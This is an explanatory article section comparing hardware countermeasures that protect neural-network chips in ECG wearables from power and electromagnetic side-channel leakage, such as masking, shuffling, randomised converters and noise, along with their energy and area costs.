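### Splitting a number into random shares

Masking splits each value into random parts, called shares, so that no single part reveals it. To mask an ECG sample of 5, the chip might pick the random number 12 and store 12 and −7, which add up to 5. The next time it processes a 5, it might store −30 and 35. Real chips make the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so every value of a share is equally likely. A measurement that depends on only one share then contains no information about the sample.

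Multiplying by a known weight is easy because the chip can multiply each share separately, without putting the shares back together. If the weight is 3, shares of 12 and −7 become 36 and −21, which add up to 15, or 3 times the original value of 5.

ReLU can't be applied to each share separately, because that would turn 12 and −7 into 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 5. The sign of the sample depends on both shares, but the chip has to compute it without combining them in one place. Operations that don't split across a sum are called nonlinear, and they account for much of masking's overhead.

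Chips usually handle these steps one bit at a time. The shares of a bit $a$ are then two bits, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $a = a_1 \oplus a_2$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An ordinary chip needs one logic gate to calculate $a$ AND $b$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. With two shares, it needs four:

$$ab = a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1 \oplus a_2b_2$$

The order in which the chip combines the products also matters. If it combined $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_1$ first, it would get $ab_1$, which equals the secret bit $a$ whenever $b_1$ is 1. To prevent this, the chip mixes in a fresh random bit, and producing random bits takes energy and space on the chip. If the weights are also secret, the chip has to split them too, and every multiplication then has the same problem.

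In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues found that masking a neural-network circuit increased its chip area multiplied by running time by a factor of 5.4, or 4.7 with a more efficient adder. Tests using millions of power traces detected no leaks from individual shares.

Masking is still vulnerable to higher-order attacks, in which an observer combines the leaks from several shares. If 5 is split into 12 and −7, a measurement that depends on 12 and another that depends on −7 together contain information about 5. Noise in both measurements makes this much harder. Dubey and colleagues also shuffled the order of the operations, which hindered a simple higher-order attack.

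### A chip that protects the input too

*A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (Maji, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), presented at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), describes a masked chip that protects both the weights and the inputs of a neural network. The chip is an accelerator, meaning that it specialises in neural-network arithmetic. One example the paper gives of a device that needs this protection is a health monitor with a classifier tailored to one patient. The chip can run one-dimensional convolutional networks, which suit signals such as ECGs.

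The chip splits every protected value into three shares. Signals inside a chip arrive at slightly different times, so a gate's output can flicker briefly before it settles, and the flicker can depend on several shares. With three shares, designers can limit each part of the circuit to two, so that a flicker can't depend on the complete value. This requires nine AND gates in place of each original one, plus the gates that mix in random bits. The chip also stores its weights in encrypted form and decrypts them with a circuit that has the same protection.

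Maji (2022), in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the costs:

| | Unprotected | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for one multiplication and addition | 2.1 picojoules | 11.5 picojoules | 5.5 times |
| Chip area, including memory | | | 1.64 times |
| Time for 50 multiplications and additions | | | 1.4 times |

In the t-test, the unprotected arithmetic showed a detectable leak after about 1,200 traces, while the protected arithmetic showed none after 2 million. The t-value grows with the square root of the number of traces, so if the noise was similar in both tests, masking must have made the difference in average power at least 40 times smaller. Recording one trace per heartbeat from a wearer with a pulse of 70, someone would need about 20 days to collect 2 million traces, and each would contain a different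 beat.

The t-test detects only differences in the average, so it can miss leaks that appear when an observer combines several shares. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a later version of the work that extends the protection to electromagnetic attacks. For a wearer, the more relevant finding it reports is that the chip also protects inputs against horizontal power analysis, the method Batina and colleagues used to recover inputs from a single trace.

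A 5.5-fold increase in energy may be practical for a watch. The heartbeat classifier by Busia and colleagues uses 0.09 millijoules per beat, or about 9 joules a day at 70 beats a minute. If masking raised this by the same factor, the classifier would use about 50 joules a day. A 300-milliamp-hour watch battery at 3.8 volts stores about 4,100 joules, so the extra energy would be about 1% of a full charge each day.

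Preparing the input is a bigger problem. The MIT chip splits the input into shares as it enters the accelerator, so an ordinary processor that filtered the signal first would handle the entire waveform unmasked. In the design by Busia and colleagues, masking only the network would protect less than 2% of the processing time.

A manufacturer could mask the main processor as well. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) describes an earlier masked processor that needed at least 1.59 times as many logic blocks and 1.84 times as many registers as an unprotected one. Its designers evaluated it on encryption, so its overhead when filtering an ECG or running a neural network is unknown.

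A more recent MIT chip is designed for devices such as smartphones. According to MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing*, it protects user data against side-channel attacks and bus probing, in which an attacker taps the connection between a chip and its memory.

### Shuffling the calculations

The chip can add up a neuron's products in any order and get the same sum, so shuffling runs the multiplications in a new random order each time. An observer may still see every multiplication, but can't tell which weight or input it involves. With seven multiplications, each comes first in about one run in seven, so averaging the signal from the first multiplication over many runs mixes together seven different weights.

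Shuffling usually adds much less overhead than masking, although sources disagree about how much masking slows a network. They all report that one earlier, fully masked network took up 5.9 times the area of the original. But Narkthong and Xu report that it took 3.5% longer to run, *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.5 times as long, and Maji's comparison gives 101 times as long for 50 multiplications and additions. Some of these figures may refer to the delay before the first result and others to the total time for a whole network.

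Shuffling requires the device to choose a random order, and that calculation can leak. The usual method, the Fisher-Yates algorithm, uses division, and an earlier team showed that the power draw of the division could reveal the order. This let them put the shuffled parts of a trace back into sequence.

Puškáč and colleagues kept the algorithm but masked the sensitive part and replaced the vulnerable division. They tested the new version on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with a very small network, with layers of seven, five, four and three neurons. A few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight from the unprotected version, but the same attack on the protected version failed even with 50,000 traces, except that it could still identify the weight's sign. A small network is easiest to attack because there are fewer possible orders.

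The new version took 4% longer to run than ordinary shuffling for layers of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for layers of 1,000. It took 4% to 10% longer than a network with no protection. It also needs memory for two lists, each about as long as the largest layer. A manufacturer could add it to an existing watch through a software update if the classifier ran on an ordinary processor.

Shuffling can run faster when it is built into the processor. One such design, ShuffleV, increases the processor's area by 22.7% and its running time by 13.7% to 41.8%. Narkthong and Xu's design, PermuteV, uses a circuit to choose the order and a modified compiler to prepare programs for it. They report a negligible effect on running time and minimal extra area. They built the processor on an FPGA and tested whether it protected the multiply-and-add operation against electromagnetic measurements.

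PermuteV shuffles multiplications in small groups, because shuffling them all at once would need a larger circuit and slow down memory access. Given 16 multiplications, it might start at number 3, run numbers 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on. Over many runs, each multiplication is about equally likely to happen at any time, which makes averaging measurements much less useful to someone trying to recover a weight.

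It is less clear that shuffling would protect an ECG. A block of four samples lasts only about 11 milliseconds at the sampling rate Busia and colleagues used, while the tall spike in a heartbeat lasts several times longer. Shuffling samples within such blocks would therefore leave the spike mostly in order. Shuffling the entire waveform would hide its shape better, but the mixture of high and low values would stay the same. Neither Puškáč and colleagues nor Narkthong and Xu tested whether shuffling protects inputs.

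### Retrofitting an existing AI chip

Shuffling in software doesn't work on an accelerator that performs many multiplications at once and gives programmers little control over their order. One example is Google's Edge TPU, whose programs can't contain if-then instructions.

*No TPU Left Behind* offers a protection that needs no changes to the chip. Developers train several versions of each layer with different weights but nearly the same behaviour, and the device randomly picks one version of each layer for every inference. Ten layers with three versions each give 59,049 combinations. An attacker who averages many runs gets a mixture of different weights.

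During training, the developers reward the versions for differing from one another as well as for accuracy. They also train random combinations of layers together, so any version of one layer works with any version of the next. In the strongest configuration, the t-value fell below 4.5 for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. Model size and running time increase in proportion to the number of versions.

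This protection makes the measurements more variable but doesn't remove the underlying difference in their averages. With enough traces, the t-value would rise above 4.5 again. The protection might still satisfy a company if it made stealing the model take too long to be worthwhile.

The method could even reduce a wearer's privacy. Because the Edge TPU can't choose between versions of a convolutional layer, it runs all of them and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Each version processes the same input, so an observer might get several measurements of the same heartbeat. *No TPU Left Behind* doesn't investigate this because its threat model is about stealing weights.

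### A defence that failed

Approximate computing saves time or energy by accepting a slightly less exact answer. MACPruning, a protection for neural networks, applies this idea to security by randomly skipping calculations that matter little to the result, so that recordings from different runs no longer line up. Its designers expected the number of recordings an attacker needs to grow exponentially.

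Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues defeated this protection in *Double Strike* (January 2026), recovering 96% of the important weights they targeted in a small network on a microcontroller. The original security analysis had overlooked one way the program's behaviour depended on which calculations were important. Casalino and colleagues had to rebuild the protection from its published description because the designers hadn't released their code, but they argue that the weakness lies in the idea itself, so a more careful program wouldn't remove it.

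When nobody has proved that a defence works, the evidence for it is usually that attacks on it have failed. MACPruning withstood its designers' tests, and ordinary shuffling seemed sound until somebody measured the step that chose the order. A manufacturer can replace a broken defence if it is in software, but if it is part of the chip, the weakness may remain in every watch already sold.

Masking has a stronger basis because mathematicians have proved that it works under certain conditions, but a real chip may not meet them. Puškáč and colleagues mention a masked neural network that other researchers later broke using heat-related power leakage. So a manufacturer should test even a provably secure design on the finished chip, preferably by having people who didn't design it try to break it.

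### Randomising the ADC

A protected classifier is little use if the ADC has already leaked the waveform, as it did in the experiments by Jeong and colleagues.

In an earlier defence, Jeong added a circuit that evens out the supply current. It protected well against one type of neural network that decodes the current, but less well against another, which could use the small irregularities the circuit left. It still kept a significant part of the information secret, but it wouldn't stop someone who held a probe directly above the converter.

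Two newer designs vary the conversion itself, so that the same voltage produces different patterns of current. MIT News describes both:

- Ashok and colleagues used random numbers to decide when each capacitor switches. They also kept the comparator running all the time, so that an observer can't see where one stage ends and the next begins. This takes 14% more chip area and suits low-power devices.
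- Chen and colleagues' converter starts its search for the right value from two random thresholds, which gives millions of possible routes to the same result. It takes no extra area and runs almost as fast as an ordinary converter, but it is more complex and suits high-speed uses such as video.

Both designs resisted power and electromagnetic attacks and used much less power than other secure analog-to-digital converters (ADCs). Ashok and colleagues' design looks like the better fit for a health wearable. Because an ADC has no model weights, both designs protect only the sensor data.

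The researchers also plan to develop chips that turn on their protection only when they detect an attack. This would save energy in a watch, which is almost never under attack. But the detector would have to notice a probe that never touches the device, and the chip would be unprotected during any attack the detector missed.

### Whose secret did the researchers test?

Each heartbeat occurs only once, so showing that a protection hides a model weight from an attacker with many recordings is weak evidence that it would also hide a heartbeat.

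| Protection | Main cost | Tested for weights | Tested for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | From 25% slower to 36 times faster for floating-point arithmetic | Yes, timing only | Yes, timing only |
| Masked accelerator | 5.5 times the energy, 1.64 times the area | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffling in software | 4% to 10% more time | Yes | No |
| Shuffling in the processor (PermuteV) | Negligible extra time | Yes | No |
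| Several versions of the weights | Time and model size grow with each version | Yes | No |
| Randomised ADCs | Up to 14% more area | Not applicable | Yes |

Perez-Tirador and colleagues' method, which randomly changes the supply voltage to hide the heart rate, is also meant to protect inputs. No one has published a test of any of these protections inside a finished watch.

A protection against input recovery might not prevent attribute recovery. An observer who can't reconstruct any sample might still recognise an abnormal heartbeat if it made the whole network draw a little more power. A program that skips multiplications by zero could also take longer for some beats than others, even if every multiplication were masked. To rule this out, researchers would have to try to identify the heartbeat's label from a protected device.

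### Metal, seals and noise

Changing the case or power supply may seem easier than redesigning the chip. A metal shield would weaken the electromagnetic field outside the watch, and even an ordinary case seems to help, as it did with Levina and colleagues' dog tracker. But any shield would need gaps for the watch's radio, optical sensor and often wireless charging. Thin metal also does little to block slowly changing magnetic fields, such as those MagWatch recorded, and a shield can't protect against a recorder already inside it.

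A tamper-evident seal or switch could reveal that someone had opened the case to measure the power supply. A switch that makes the watch display a warning would be more useful than a seal inside the case that the owner never sees. Neither would help against a probe held outside the watch, and a dishonest repairer would have a good excuse for opening the case.

Supply-chain checks can reduce the risk of a hardware trojan and don't use the watch's battery. They include choosing suppliers carefully, inspecting samples of chips and keeping track of who handles replacement parts. Even a perfect inspection would show only that the chip matches its design, so it wouldn't catch leakage that comes from the design itself.

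Designers can also try to hide the signal electrically. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes analog filters and balanced logic. Analog filters smooth out brief changes in the power supply, but they don't hide how long a calculation takes. Balanced logic makes the same number of bits switch in every operation, for example by pairing each wire with another that carries the opposite value. The number 7 (0111) then travels with 1000, and 8 (1000) travels with 0111, so both cases involve four ones. This pairing needs about twice as many wires, and small differences between the paired wires can still leak information.

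The survey's third method, deliberately adding noise, may protect a heartbeat better than a model weight. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces an attacker needs. A patient attacker can collect the extra traces for a weight, which stays fixed, but not for a single heartbeat. But moderate noise might not be enough against a leak as strong as the one from Jeong and colleagues' unprotected ADC.

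Generating noise also uses power. In the design by Busia and colleagues, a noise circuit that draws 2 milliwatts would add an average of 0.01 milliwatts if it ran only during the neural network's 5 milliseconds a second, and about 0.56 milliwatts if it also covered the 277 milliseconds of filtering and peak detection. The higher figure is more than the health-monitoring chip by Machetti and colleagues draws while it collects samples.
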